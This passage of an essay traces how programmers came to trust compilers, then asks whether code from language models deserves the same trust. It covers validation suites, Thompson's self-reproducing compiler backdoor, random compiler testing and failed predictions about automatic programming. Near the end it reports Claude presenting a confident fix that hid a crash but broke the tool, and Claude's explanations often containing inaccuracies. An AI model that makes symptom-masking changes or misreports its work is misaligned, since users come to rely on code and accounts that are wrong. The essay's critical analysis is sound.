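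Ryckman also remembered many translation errors at General Motors, where programmers read object programs for fun. The laboratory still adopted FORTRAN quickly, perhaps partly because programmers had to check their answers anyway. Ryckman said that the 704 itself often developed a fault before it could finish a large program. A wrong answer could come from the programmer, the compiler or the machine, and a trial run on a problem with a known answer could expose errors from any of them.

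### What took the place of reading

Programmers can't tell whether an object program is wrong unless they know what it should have done. Sayre's FORTRAN manual of October 1956 set this out in 51 pages. For example, FORTRAN discards the remainder when it divides integers, so 7 divided by 2 gives 3. A programmer who expected 3.5 has made a mistake, but if the program gets 4, the fault lies in the compiler or the machine.

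A written definition helps only if compiler writers follow it. *Programming Language Standards*, a Navy paper by Baird and Oliver from about 1977, describes COBOL compilers from before 1968 that were incompatible despite starting from the same specification. Manufacturers broke the specification's rules at will, partly because the committee in charge changed it many times a year. National standards for FORTRAN in 1966 and COBOL in 1968 gave manufacturers a more stable definition to follow.

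Precise definitions could also be hard to use. The draft standard for PL/I defined the language through the workings of an imaginary machine. Baird and Oliver give the example of a statement that creates a table of five numbers with the initial value 0:

```
DECLARE A (5) INITIAL (0)
```

This sets only the first of the five numbers to zero, but a reader had to work through nearly two pages of small print to find that out. A programmer who assumed it set all five might well have blamed the compiler.

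Compilers also gave the same output for the same input. When a customer reported a wrong result, Backus's group could compile the same statements, reproduce the failure, and compile them again to confirm the repair. The FORTRAN compiler did make random choices when it estimated how often each part of a program would run. But it used those estimates only to decide how to use the index registers, so different random choices might have changed a program's speed but not its answers.

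Because every installation had the same compiler, each also benefited when others found errors. Suppose a fault affects one program in 1,000. An installation that compiles ten programs a week encounters it about once in two years, but 60 such installations together encounter it every week or two. Once one of them reports it, a single correction can protect them all. This works best for ordinary programs. A program with a rare combination of features may be the first to trigger a fault, and users may not notice a fault that makes answers only slightly wrong.

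Programmers could also avoid object code more easily once compilers described mistakes in terms of the source program. In 1954 Backus's group had expected FORTRAN to need hardly any debugging, so the first release had weak error checking. Its operator's manual contained 32 pages of error stops, many of them cryptic. But one message worked well at a Westinghouse laboratory, which received an unlabelled deck of cards in April 1957 and guessed that it was FORTRAN. The compiler reported a missing comma in a particular statement, and the test program then printed 28 pages of correct results with a few formatting errors. By 1958 Backus could describe a compiler that listed faulty statements and the type of error in each.

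IBM's *FORTRAN IV G Programmers Guide* (1966) describes a compiler that graded each compilation with a code: 0 for no errors, 4 for warnings, 8 for errors that might make the program fail, 12 for errors that made running it impossible, and 16 if the compiler had to stop. A programmer could write COND=(7,LT) on the card that opened the job, and the computer would abandon the job if the code was greater than 7. Otherwise the object program could run without anyone having read it. But the code graded only the source program, so a compiler that mistranslated a correct program could still return 0.

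### Testing the compiler itself

The US Navy was not satisfied with waiting for customers to find errors. According to Grace Hopper, it had at least one of every kind of computer and wanted the same answers from all of them. A standards committee had taken up the idea of test programs for COBOL in January 1963. The Air Force ordered a testing system in April 1967, and Electronic Systems Division's *User's Manual COBOL Compiler Validation System* (1970) documents the work. Baird and Oliver credit the first working set of tests to a Navy group under Hopper. By December 1969 that set had grown to 55 programs, totaling 18,000 lines, and could test the full standard.

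The Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service's *Validation Summary Report* (1978) describes how the service tested compilers. Each test program used features of COBOL and printed whether the results matched the expected ones. If the compiler rejected a test, the staff removed that test and ran the program again. One error they found in IBM's OS/VS COBOL was an unexpected result when a program filled a decimal field with a repeated character. Michael Shapiro, who worked on a competing compiler, recalled with some pride that the service had found only four problems in it (Shapiro, in *COBOL compilers*). A 1975 federal regulation required validation of the government's new compilers and gave manufacturers 12 months to correct any deviations.

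The tests left out a surprisingly basic part of the language. The COBOL standard let each manufacturer decide how many digits to keep in the middle of a calculation, so the testing service removed all COMPUTE statements, which evaluate formulas. Consider this one:

```
COMPUTE TOTAL ROUNDED = 1.00 / 3 * 3
```

Suppose a program divides 1 by 3 and multiplies the result by 3. A compiler that keeps two decimal places gets 0.33 and then 0.99. One that keeps ten gets 0.9999999999, which it rounds to 1.00. Both follow the standard, so a company could move from one validated compiler to another and find its accounts off by a cent.

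The government also refused to guarantee the report's accuracy. The results applied only to one version of the compiler on one computer and operating system, and manufacturers changed their compilers several times a year.

### When did programmers stop reading?

No survey seems to have asked programmers when they stopped checking object programs, so we have to estimate the date from indirect evidence. In 1958 Backus still listed, among the compiler's possible outputs, a symbolic version of the object program that programmers could alter and assemble themselves. Interest in the object program seems to have faded by the late 1960s. In a forum discussion, Ertl (2023) quotes a programmer who discovered the option for printing the generated code not long after starting to learn FORTRAN and PL/I on IBM's System/360. The programmer had evidently begun without it, though this is one person's memory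 after half a century. Corbató's 1969 account of Multics is better evidence. Good programmers there did not realise how much machine code some of their PL/I statements produced, and they would have known if they had routinely read it.

Programmers probably stopped routinely checking the compiler's output for ordinary scientific and business programs during the 1960s. Some still read object code to make their programs faster or to work out, from a printout of memory, which statement had failed.

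If the trust began this early, validation suites cannot explain it. FORTRAN was already in wide use on the 704 in 1958, eight years before it had a national standard and eleven years before the Navy finished its 55 COBOL tests. Early users relied on checking their answers and reporting faults. The later suites did more to make different manufacturers' compilers agree than to establish trust, and that agreement mattered most to customers who owned several kinds of computer.

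### Thompson's login program

All these safeguards were designed to catch honest mistakes. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how someone could deliberately evade them.

Thompson altered a C compiler so that it recognised the source program for the Unix login command and added a secret password to the object program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting compiler, and restored the original source. From then on, a compiler built from the clean source was still corrupt, and it added the secret password whenever it compiled the login command. Reading the source of either program would not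 have revealed this, and neither would running a validation suite, unless the suite happened to include the login command.

David A. Wheeler published a defence in 2005. Someone who suspects a compiler first compiles its clean source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If neither compiler has been tampered with, the second result should match the suspect compiler's object program bit for bit. The test works only if compiling the same source always gives the same output, and it fails if someone has corrupted both compilers in the same way.

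Attackers have used a simpler version of Thompson's idea. In 2015 developers in China downloaded unofficial copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tools. These copies added malicious code to the iPhone applications built with them, and some infected applications got into Apple's store. As in Thompson's attack, the developers' own source code was clean, but the altered tools did not reproduce themselves.

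### Random tests and proofs

Compilers also still contain honest mistakes. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah reported on three years of testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers didn't know in advance what a random program should print, so they compiled each one with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. Csmith had to avoid operations that the C standard leaves undefined, such as writing past the end of an array, because correct compilers can produce different results for them.

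The group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. Some of the faults affected very simple code:

```
int foo (void) {
  signed char x = 1;
  unsigned char y = 255;
  return x > y;
}
```

Since 1 is not greater than 255, this function should return 0. The version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 made it return 1.

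More recent tests keep finding errors. In 2024 Shaohua Li, Theodoros Theodoridis and Zhendong Su described testing compilers by inserting functions from real software into random programs. In nine months they reported 132 bugs in GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source C compilers, and most were miscompilations. WhiteFox, another 2024 system, used language models to analyse a compiler's optimisation code and write programs to trigger it. It found about 100 bugs, mainly in compilers for machine-learning software.

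These totals partly reflect how hard people have looked, and they are weak evidence of how often compiler bugs harm ordinary users. In 2019, Michaël Marcozzi and colleagues studied that harm by taking a sample of old LLVM miscompilation bugs that random testing had found, and compiling 309 software packages with and without each bug. Almost half of the bugs changed the object code of at least one package, but they caused only two failures in the packages' own tests. Those tests could have missed some damage, but the study suggests that programmers take only a small risk by not reading compiled code.

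Xavier Leroy and his colleagues tried to remove that risk with a mathematical proof. Their compiler, CompCert, translates most of C, and a computer-checked proof shows that the resulting assembly code behaves only as the source program permits. Yang's group spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no case in which the version under development in early 2011 produced wrong code. In every other compiler they tested, they had found errors in the middle stages, where most optimisation happens.

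Researchers had earlier found errors in CompCert that its proof did not cover. Some were in the unproved part that first processes the source program. Another came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a 16-bit limit on the number in a certain instruction. The compiler could therefore produce an invalid instruction without contradicting the proof, although the assembler then rejected it. The proof also assumes that the assembler, the linker, the hardware and the software that checks the proof work correctly, and it does not cover source programs whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined. In 2009 Leroy reported that programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12 per cent slower than those compiled with GCC at its second optimisation level, so most programmers had little reason to switch.

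### Object code in aircraft

Aviation authorities require developers to test the object program that will fly, whatever the compiler's reputation. This requirement appears in DO-178C, the software standard for civil aircraft, and in its 1992 predecessor, DO-178B. If the tests succeed, the authorities accept the compiler for that product only.

The strictest rules apply to level A software, where a failure could cause a catastrophe. Developers must show that their tests have exercised all of the code. They may usually measure this on the source program, but if the compiler adds object code that they cannot trace to any source statement, they must verify that code separately. DO-178B gives the example of a check that an array index is within bounds. If the compiler inserts the check, tests that cover every line of the source may never make it fail, leaving the code that handles a failure untested.

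This gives manufacturers a reason to avoid heavy optimisation. Backus's group was delighted when FORTRAN produced instructions that matched no source statement, but in a flight-control program such instructions mean extra work. In 2011 engineers from Airbus and French research institutes evaluated CompCert for flight-control software, hoping that its proof would let them use optimised code that resembled the source less closely.

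### Faithful translations of wrong programs

Compilers have earned trust in their translations, but even a perfect compiler only guarantees that the object program does what the source program specifies. A correct translation of the COBOL payroll program may still underpay someone by $100 if the programmer left out the SIZE ERROR clause.

Hopper made a similar distinction when she argued for her first compiler, A-0, in 1952. It joined tested subroutines with a tested program, so programmers could make only "major mistakes in logic". Those mistakes could still ruin the result. The 1957 FORTRAN job gave wrong answers at first because one statement was wrong and the compiler had translated it as written. Backus's group had already suggested a check for this problem in 1954, which was to work back from the FORTRAN statements to the specification and see whether it was the right one. That check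 requires somebody to read the source program and know what it is for.

The two kinds of trust can be hard to separate when the language definition itself has gaps. In 2009 security researchers found a serious flaw in a Linux network driver that contained these lines:

```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
...
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The first line uses `tun`, which should hold the address of some data. The later lines check whether it holds an address at all. The C standard leaves a program's behaviour undefined if it uses an empty address this way, so GCC assumed that `tun` was valid after the first line and deleted the check. The programmer had put the lines in the wrong order and GCC had followed the standard, but someone who read only the source would have seen a safety check that was missing from the object program. Linux developers now compile the kernel with an option that makes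 GCC keep such checks.

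## Which predictions about automatic programming came true?

Programmers came to trust compilers and still kept their jobs. Sceptics who had doubted that a machine could do the coding were therefore at least partly wrong, and so were some enthusiasts who had expected it to leave programmers with almost nothing to do. How wrong they were depends on their exact words, but the only evidence for some of the most famous predictions is what somebody remembered decades later.

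Other predictions were recorded in writing. IBM (1954) sent future customers a 29-page report on what FORTRAN would do. Hopper's *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers* (1955), presented at a conference in Louisiana, identified which parts of a programmer's work a computer could not help with. Herbert Simon made his forecast in a 1960 essay, and James Martin, a prolific writer on computing, published *Application Development Without Programmers* in 1981. The software engineer David Parnas wrote about automatic programming in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising the US government on missile defence. Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* followed in 1986.

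| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper's critics, about 1952 | A computer could not write a program | None | Recalled in 1978 | False |
| Programmers, about 1954 | Nobody could automate efficient programming | None | Recalled from 1976 on | Largely false |
| John von Neumann, 1954 | FORTRAN was a wasted effort | None | Recalled decades later | False, if he said it |
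| IBM, 1954 | FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging" | None | Written at the time | False |
| IBM, 1954 | Solving a problem would cost less than half as much | None | Written at the time | Partly true |
| Backus's group, 1954–56 | The compiler would be ready in about six months | Six months | Recalled in 1978 | False |
| Hopper, 1955 | A computer could not assist with analysis | None | Written at the time | True of early compilers, false now |
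| Sellers of FLOW-MATIC and COBOL, 1958–60 | Managers could use English-like languages with little training | None | A manual and a later interview | Largely false |
| Simon, 1960 | Programming was likelier to become extinct than all-powerful | 1985, by implication | Written at the time | Too vague |
| Martin, 1981 | Most computers would have to do some of their work without programmers | None | Written at the time | True, but the book's title promised more |
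| Parnas, 1985 | Requests that leave out the algorithm would not be a practical way to program real-time systems | None | Written at the time | True for decades, now doubtful |
| Brooks, 1986 | No single development would make programming ten times as productive within a decade | 1996 | Written at the time | True |

Nine of the twelve predictions have no deadline, which makes the scoring unfair to sceptics. Events can refute a claim that something is impossible but can never finally confirm it, whereas they can confirm but never refute a claim that it will happen one day. Sceptics therefore look worse the later the predictions are scored.

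### The critics of the 1950s

Hopper recalled in 1978, without naming anybody, that "the Establishment" had told her a computer could only do arithmetic and had none of a human being's imagination and dexterity. If people did say this in 1952, they were already wrong, because her colleague Betty Holberton had written the Sort-Merge Generator, which took a user's description of some files and produced a program to sort and merge them. In 1953 another colleague, Harry Kahrimanian, completed a program that did calculus. Given instructions to multiply *z* by *t*, it wrote the instructions for the derivative, *z* d*t* + *t* d*z*.

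When Hopper proposed programming in English, her managers objected that computers couldn't understand English words. She agreed that computers understood nothing, but said a compiler just had to compare patterns of digits. She claimed only that she could make a computer do anything she could completely define.

The programmers who doubted that compiled code could be efficient also left little in writing. Backus quotes a 1954 article by J. H. Brown and John Carr, who reported that many professional users opposed even letting people enter decimal numbers. These users thought the uninitiated should not be instructing a machine. But Brown and Carr did not share this attitude, and the passage contains no forecast about efficiency.

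In May 1954, while planning FORTRAN, Backus and Harlan Herrick asked in print whether a machine could translate mathematical notation into a sufficiently economical program at a sufficiently low cost. By November their group predicted that it could. FORTRAN proved them roughly right for ordinary scientific work, though experts could still write faster inner loops.

In a passage reposted under the title *A real programmer would not stoop to wasting machine capacity*, the mathematician Richard Hamming recalled three objections that programmers raised to automatic programming: it could not be done, it would waste machine time, and no respectable programmer would use it. The second objection was true of most automatic programming systems then in use.

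### What did von Neumann say?

John von Neumann, whose 1945 report set out the basic design of most later computers, is the most famous supposed sceptic. In 1954 he spent one day a week reviewing IBM's projects as a consultant. According to *John Louis Von Neumann* (Lee, 1995), Backus remembered him asking, "Why would you want more than machine language?" Frank Beckman, who was also there, remembered him dismissing FORTRAN as an application of Alan Turing's idea of a "short code".

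Backus gave another version in an interview for Shasha and Lazere, in *John Backus*. He recalled that von Neumann did not see programming as a big problem and thought FORTRAN a wasted effort. He also recalled a technical objection, that with floating-point arithmetic "you wouldn't know what you were getting". That objection was reasonable, because a machine that keeps eight digits loses the 0.4 without warning when it adds 0.4 to 10,000,000. Subtracting 10,000,000 then gives 0 instead of 0.4.

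None of these accounts is backed by a document from 1954. Beckman's fits best with what von Neumann wrote. In *The Computer and the Brain*, published in 1958 after his death, he described short codes as a way to make one machine imitate another with more convenient instructions, and credited Turing with showing in 1937 that this was possible. Unlike the people who said a machine could not do the job, von Neumann probably thought FORTRAN was unoriginal or not worth the money. If so, he misjudged the economics.

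A second story has even weaker sources. Donald Gillies, a graduate student of von Neumann's, supposedly wrote an assembler to avoid translating programs by hand. Von Neumann was reportedly furious that Gillies had used a scientific instrument for clerical work. Lee gives no source and presents von Neumann's words as a paraphrase. *Making Programs Faster*, a set of slides, attributes the story to Doug Jones, a former student of Gillies, and adds the caution "if true". Gillies died in 1975, so he can't confirm it. Even if the story is accurate, von Neumann was complaining about the use of scarce machine time when graduate students cost him very little, not making a forecast.

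### The FORTRAN group's forecasts

Backus's group based its cost forecast on a breakdown of each dollar spent on solving a problem. Analysis and programming took less than 25 cents, and staff time for coding and debugging took more than 25. Machine time took about 25 cents for debugging and about 25 for the final runs. If FORTRAN eliminated coding and debugging, only the analysis and the final runs would remain, at slightly less than 50 cents.

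FORTRAN did not eliminate coding and debugging. By 1957 Backus's group had lowered its forecast to a cut of more than four-fifths, and when Backus showed the original sentence at a conference in 1978, he added an exclamation mark after "debugging". The forecast that costs would fall by more than half came closer. The Service Bureau Corporation's fourfold saving would have reduced each dollar of cost to 62.5 cents if it applied only to coding and debugging, or to about 44 cents if it also covered analysis. General Motors' ratio of 2½ to 1 gives 70 and 55 cents under the same assumptions.

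The group also expected the 704's output to almost double, since debugging would no longer take up half the usable machine time. But the first FORTRAN needed the whole machine. Ryckman recalled in the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* that a session rarely took less than 10 or 15 minutes, so the laboratory booked machine time in 15-minute blocks. Within a month the laboratory was running FORTRAN under its own operating system, which wasted less machine time. Nobody seems to have measured whether output doubled.

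The worst forecast was about the group's own work. According to the *Transcript of Presentation*, the group gave customers an estimate of six months and kept giving the same estimate for the next two years. The 1954 report had called the methods by which FORTRAN would operate "well understood". But the group did not begin work on the compiler until early 1955, and later had to add two sections to deal with index registers.

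### The end of the programmer

*Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* dates the first prediction that programmers would become unnecessary to 1959, when the planning of COBOL began. But the planners it quotes agreed only that "more people should be able to program" and wanted a language suitable for inexperienced programmers. This was an aim rather than a forecast, and they largely achieved it. People selling the languages made the stronger promises that managers could use FLOW-MATIC and vice-presidents could read COBOL after very little training.

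Writing about what corporations would be like in 1985, Simon dismissed the fear that programmers would become a powerful elite. He called it "far more likely" that their occupation would become extinct, because computers would increasingly program themselves. Neither happened. This doesn't show whether Simon was right about which was more likely, since a forecaster who gave extinction a 10 per cent chance and an elite 1 per cent could have written the same sentence. People usually read it as a forecast of extinction by 1985, and that forecast was false. In 1965 Simon also wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of any work a man could do, and that prediction failed too.

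Martin's title suggests a similar forecast, but the line people usually quote from the book is more modest. He argued that the number of computers was growing so much faster than the number of programmers that most computers would have to do at least part of their work without programmers. The personal computer soon made this true. Millions of people used spreadsheets and database queries without hiring a programmer, and professional programming grew as well.

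### Does the pattern hold?

In most of these cases, sceptics were wrong about a limited technical task, such as turning formulas into efficient machine code, while enthusiasts were wrong about how much work would remain afterwards and how many people would want it done.

Even the table contains exceptions. Backus's group, the most successful enthusiasts of the period, misjudged how long even the bounded task of writing the compiler would take. Von Neumann, if Backus remembered correctly, underestimated the cost of programming rather than what a compiler could do.

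A pattern is also easy to find in the cases that suggested it, so it's worth trying on others:

- *Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), a set of MIT course notes, classed coding, typing and debugging as essentially routine operations that a computer could in principle take over. Compilers took over much of the coding, but debugging and typing remained.
- Bauer (1956), in *Use of Automatic Programming*, expected available computing power to grow at least fourfold that year and doubted that the training of programmers could keep up. He was an advocate of automatic programming who got demand right, as the shortage of the 1960s showed.
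- In *Questions and Discussion* (1960), from a conference on machine translation, a speaker named Mersel doubted that a linguist could write a successful program without knowing the machine. He added that users also had to know their problem, because "a machine unfortunately is an idiot". Later languages made the first point less true, but the second held.
- In 1981 a British company sold a program generator called The Last One, supposedly the last program that a human would need to write. It was not.
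- In 1987 the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* called programming a profession with no future. The specialist it interviewed, Ezra Ben-Kochav, said that new tools halved development time and reduced the need for skill. By 2024 the United States had only 121,200 people classified as computer programmers, but about 1.7 million software developers.

Bauer does not fit the pattern, but the others mostly do. This is modest support, since these are five cases that happened to survive. The pattern also cannot help forecasters if they can tell which tasks were bounded only afterwards. Hopper's critics, for example, thought writing a program needed imagination because they did not see it as a bounded task. It came to look bounded after somebody had found rules for it.

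### Which predictions do people remember?

Lists of failed predictions are a poor guide to how often forecasters are wrong, because a ridiculous forecast makes a better story than a sensible one. Suppose 70 out of 100 forecasts were right, and people remember one in ten of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. They will remember 7 successes and 15 failures, and conclude that forecasters are wrong about two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

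One prediction in the 1954 report came true but is rarely mentioned. Backus's group wrote that every future IBM computer should have a system like FORTRAN, which would make it cheaper to move programs to new machines. IBM went on to supply FORTRAN for one machine after another. Shasha and Lazere quote Backus as saying that he had no idea it would be used on other machines. Backus had explained more carefully in 1981 that the group expected other machines to have similar systems, but did not expect them to use nearly the same language.

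Some of the early supporters are equally obscure. Harry Cantrell of General Electric backed FORTRAN from the beginning. Walter Ramshaw of United Aircraft was confident enough to lend the project Roy Nutt, who wrote much of the compiler while still employed by United Aircraft. Lending him was a big risk because most customers doubted the system, but the project succeeded.

Many other people made no prediction because they weren't interested. Hopper took 200 copies of her 1952 paper on A-0 to a conference in Pittsburgh and brought about 100 home. According to Backus, only three of the 21 articles in the *Journal of the ACM* in 1955 were about general-purpose programming aids. This indifference is easy to mistake for a belief that compilers were impossible.

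Most of the testimony about the sceptics also comes from the people who proved them wrong, and people can misremember even without a motive. Backus believed for years that he had got the idea of using algebra in FORTRAN from a demonstration of Laning and Zierler's system. Then Laning sent him a copy of the letter in which Backus had asked for the demonstration, dated 21 May 1954, which showed that the FORTRAN project was already under way when he wrote it.

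Later retellings have added further errors. Haldar writes in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* that a 1958 survey found FORTRAN had generated over half of all code running on IBM computers. The survey covered only 26 IBM 704 installations, and it counted problems rather than code. Haldar's version makes the sceptics' defeat look faster and more complete than it was.

### What have language models overturned?

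Parnas and Brooks gave reasons for their scepticism, so we can see which reasons have failed. Brooks accepted that program generators worked well in a few fields, such as sorting and solving differential equations. In these fields a few parameters describe the problem, and experts have explicit rules for choosing among known methods. He found it hard to see how generators could work for ordinary software, which seldom has these properties. This was a fair summary of the 35 years since Holberton's generator, which also sorted files. But language models now write ordinary software from a description. They learned from existing programs, so nobody had to write down rules for choosing a method.

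Brooks also expected little help from artificial intelligence, because its branches seemed to have little in common. He could not see how image recognition, for example, would make much difference to programming. In 2012 a neural network's success at recognising images drew money and researchers to the methods that later produced language models. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 for translating text, now underlies systems that handle images, speech and code.

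Parnas thought a request that did not describe an algorithm would usually produce a hopelessly inefficient program, and that writing one that did was already programming. He is no longer right about everyday software. A language model asked to solve some quadratic equations will choose a sensible formula without being given one. But Parnas confined his forecast to systems with strict time limits and little computing capacity, where there is less evidence about language models.

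He also called automatic programming a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers already had. That describes FORTRAN and its successors well. Someone could extend it to language models by calling English a programming language, but then no system could count as evidence against his claim.

Parnas's main objection to missile-defence software still holds. Nobody knew enough about an enemy's future weapons and decoys to write a trustworthy specification, and a better way of producing code does not provide that knowledge. Brooks's one forecast with a deadline also held, because no single development brought a tenfold gain in productivity by 1996. Language models came after that deadline, so their effect on productivity cannot refute the forecast.

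Coding agents have refuted the belief, held even by the enthusiasts of the 1950s, that only a human could analyze a problem. An agent can now read a vague request, ask what it means, compare several methods and recommend one. Jones (1954), in *A Survey of Automatic Coding Techniques for Digital Computers*, wrote that a human had to do the original analysis, although a machine could do the rest. Hopper agreed the following year that "the process of analysis cannot be assisted by the computer itself".

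## Can code from language models be trusted as compiled code is?

Even when a coding agent has done the analysis, its users have to decide whether to run the code without reading it. Programmers stopped reading compiled code because a written definition fixed what each source program meant, the compiler gave the same output every time, and one correction to the compiler could reach every user. Language models differ from compilers in all three respects.

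| | Compiler | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the input | A language definition fixes it, with some gaps | It depends on what the user had in mind |
| Same input again | Same behaviour, usually the same object program | Often a different program |
| Location of an error | In the compiler, which all its users share | In one generated program, though similar errors recur in others |
| Correction | The makers fix the compiler and everyone recompiles | Someone has to edit each program |
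| Text that people keep and edit | The source program | Usually the generated code |

### One request, two programs

Suppose a payroll manager asks for a function that gives the average hours on this week's time cards, and some of the cards are blank. A model might write this in Python, a popular high-level language:

```
def average_hours(cards):
    hours = [card.hours or 0 for card in cards]
    return sum(hours) / len(hours)
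```

It might equally write this:

```
def average_hours(cards):
    hours = [card.hours for card in cards if card.hours is not None]
    return sum(hours) / len(hours)
```

The first version counts a blank card as zero hours, and the second leaves it out. If two cards show 40 and 38 hours and a third is blank, the first gives an average of 26 and the second gives 39. Both do what the manager asked. The average of 26 is better for working out how much labour the firm used per employee, and 39 is better for describing a typical working week.

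Once either version is written, the definition of Python determines what it does. If a compiler or interpreter made the second version print 26, its makers would have to accept that this was a fault, but the manager cannot make the same case against the model.

Better models will not remove this difference. The programmer Alperen Keles argued that even a model that never made things up and always produced some plausible version of what the user wanted would still have to fill gaps, because programming in ordinary language is "functionally underspecified by default". His argument is quoted in the online discussion *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers*.

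### Would repeatable output help?

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely piece. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely piece, so in principle the same prompt always produces the same program.

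If that program counts blank cards as zero, a manager who wanted them left out will now get the wrong answer every time. The repeatability is also easily lost. Changing "average" to "mean" in the prompt could change how the program treats blank cards, even though the manager intended no change. Loukides (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, added that developers keep updating their models, so even an unchanged prompt may produce different code later.

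Compilers can vary their output and still be trusted. Das (2025), a programmer comparing compilers with language models, noted that optimising compilers are sometimes non-deterministic, and that people accept this as long as the object program keeps the meaning of the source. FORTRAN I used random numbers to plan its index registers. Trust depends on having a rule that separates right output from wrong, which repeatability does not supply. Repeatability makes faults easier to reproduce, but programmers who use language models can get that benefit by saving the generated program.

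### Which text do people keep?

Das thought this was the one fundamental difference between the two. People who use a compiler keep the source program and can throw the object program away, but people who use a language model usually keep the generated code, edit it, and give it back to the model when they want a change. Das compared this to storing and debugging a compiler's binary output.

Loukides used the phrase "repository of determinism", borrowed from fellow writer Kevlin Henney, for the text that specifies exactly what the computer will do. As compilers improved, this repository moved up from machine code to the source program. Language models have not moved it again, since programmers still consult the source program when something goes wrong.

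Variation between runs is therefore less alarming than it sounds, because once an agent has written `average_hours`, the function treats blank cards the same way every week until somebody changes it. But the manager's request may be lost along with the conversation. A later programmer or agent would then find code that skips blank cards and no record of whether anyone chose that.

Keeping the generated code also affects how errors get fixed. Compilers still have many errors. *GapForge* (2026) describes a tool that found four miscompilations in GCC and LLVM with test programs it generated in 24 hours. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) reports 25 in the compiler for Solidity, a language used to write financial contracts on blockchains. Random testing caught 17 of those early enough for the compiler's developers to fix them before they reached production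 use.

If a model writes the wrong overtime rule for a company's payroll, correcting the rule fixes only that company's payroll. The model's developer can train the next version to make the mistake less often, but programs that already contain it stay wrong. Thousands of programs may contain the same mistake, each in slightly different code, so nobody can send out a single correction as IBM did with its cards in 1957.

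### The next compiler?

Writers who call language models the next compiler are mostly making a claim about abstraction. In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar replied to critics that the analogy meant that describing a program in ordinary language is another large step up, as FORTRAN was from assembly language, not that models share every property of compilers. Haldar had written in an earlier essay that the present debate has "exactly the same shape" as the one in the 1950s. Das partly agreed, since complaints that models write bad code and take away control apply almost word for word to early compilers.

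Haldar also argued that all engineering combines unreliable components. This is true, but engineers need a way to notice when a component has failed. Computer networks often lose data, but they still work because the receiving computer can detect the loss and have the data sent again. The equivalent for generated code would be a dependable check on whether the program is right, which is very difficult when the request is ambiguous.

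*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, responded to people at a New York conference who expected developers to stop looking at code altogether. It argued that compilers became accepted because they preserve the meaning of programs, but that a request such as "add error handling to this function" has no single meaning to preserve. The request could mean checking the inputs, returning an error code or writing to a log.

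The article's main example is weaker than it looks. Three leading models translated a C function that adds 1 to an integer into Python, and all three wrote `return n + 1`. Trail of Bits objected that this changes the meaning, because Python integers can grow without limit, while C integers have a maximum and the C standard leaves the result of exceeding it undefined. But a compiler only has to produce behaviour that the source program permits. C permits any behaviour in that case, so the Python version meets that requirement. The original programmer may have relied on what one compiler did with the largest integer, but no translator could learn that from the C code.

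The article's second story is more persuasive. A developer asked Claude to help with a crash in Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that looks for copied code. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself and rewrote the function. The tool stopped crashing but no longer produced any output. The actual cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which a Mac normally treats as the same name. Vendetect's tests failed after the change, so running them would have exposed the mistake. The incident shows how a fix presented with confidence can remove a symptom and break the program, though it is a single case with a 2025 model.

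Other sceptics point to what it takes to make a compiler dependable. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, described production compilers as the work of a software community rather than just pieces of code. FORTRAN's first summer is an early example of such work. Pike, in *AI Won't Eat Compilers*, argued that a compiler has to fail less than once in a billion times. GitHub, which stores and builds software for other companies, reported running 15,000 build jobs an hour in 2023. If each job used a translator that was right 99.9 per cent of the time, about 15 builds would fail every hour.

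Pike criticized the idea of a model that turns source programs directly into machine code, but agents have little reason to do this when they can run an ordinary compiler. Haldar's view of abstraction can still hold despite all these objections. However, it gives programmers no reason to stop checking the code, and the sceptics have the better argument on that question.

### How often is generated code wrong?

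The error rate of generated code depends heavily on the task and on whether the model can run what it writes. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) gives figures for 838 C++ programs that three models wrote from prompts without worked examples. Of these programs, 89.5 per cent compiled. The researchers could run tests on 470 of the programs, and only 91 of those, or 19.4 per cent, passed every test. Adding worked examples to the prompts made no clear difference.

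They also ran the programs under a sanitizer, a tool that detects faults such as reading memory outside an array. It found faults in 16.8 per cent of the models' programs and 8.3 per cent of the human ones. The researchers estimated that the models' programs had 2.3 times the odds of a fault, but the margin of error ranges from almost no difference to a fivefold one. An agent that could compile and test its work would probably have removed many of these faults.

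*Between the Commits* (2026) followed a project of that kind, a Python tool called Extractor written entirely by Claude. Of the events the researchers checked, 14.3 per cent introduced an error, but tests that Claude had also written caught these errors before the code was saved to the project's history. Claude's explanations also needed checking, since roughly one response in four or five contained at least one inaccuracy. The explanations were accurate 94.3 per cent of the time when Claude reported or verified a fact, and 79.4 per cent when it proposed a change to the design.

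Security flaws are harder to catch this way, because a flawed program usually still does everything its user asked. In 2025 Veracode, which sells tools for finding such flaws, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks in which a known type of flaw was possible, and found flaws in 45 per cent of the results. It chose tasks where flaws were likely, so the figure does not apply to generated code in general. The figure also predates the current models.

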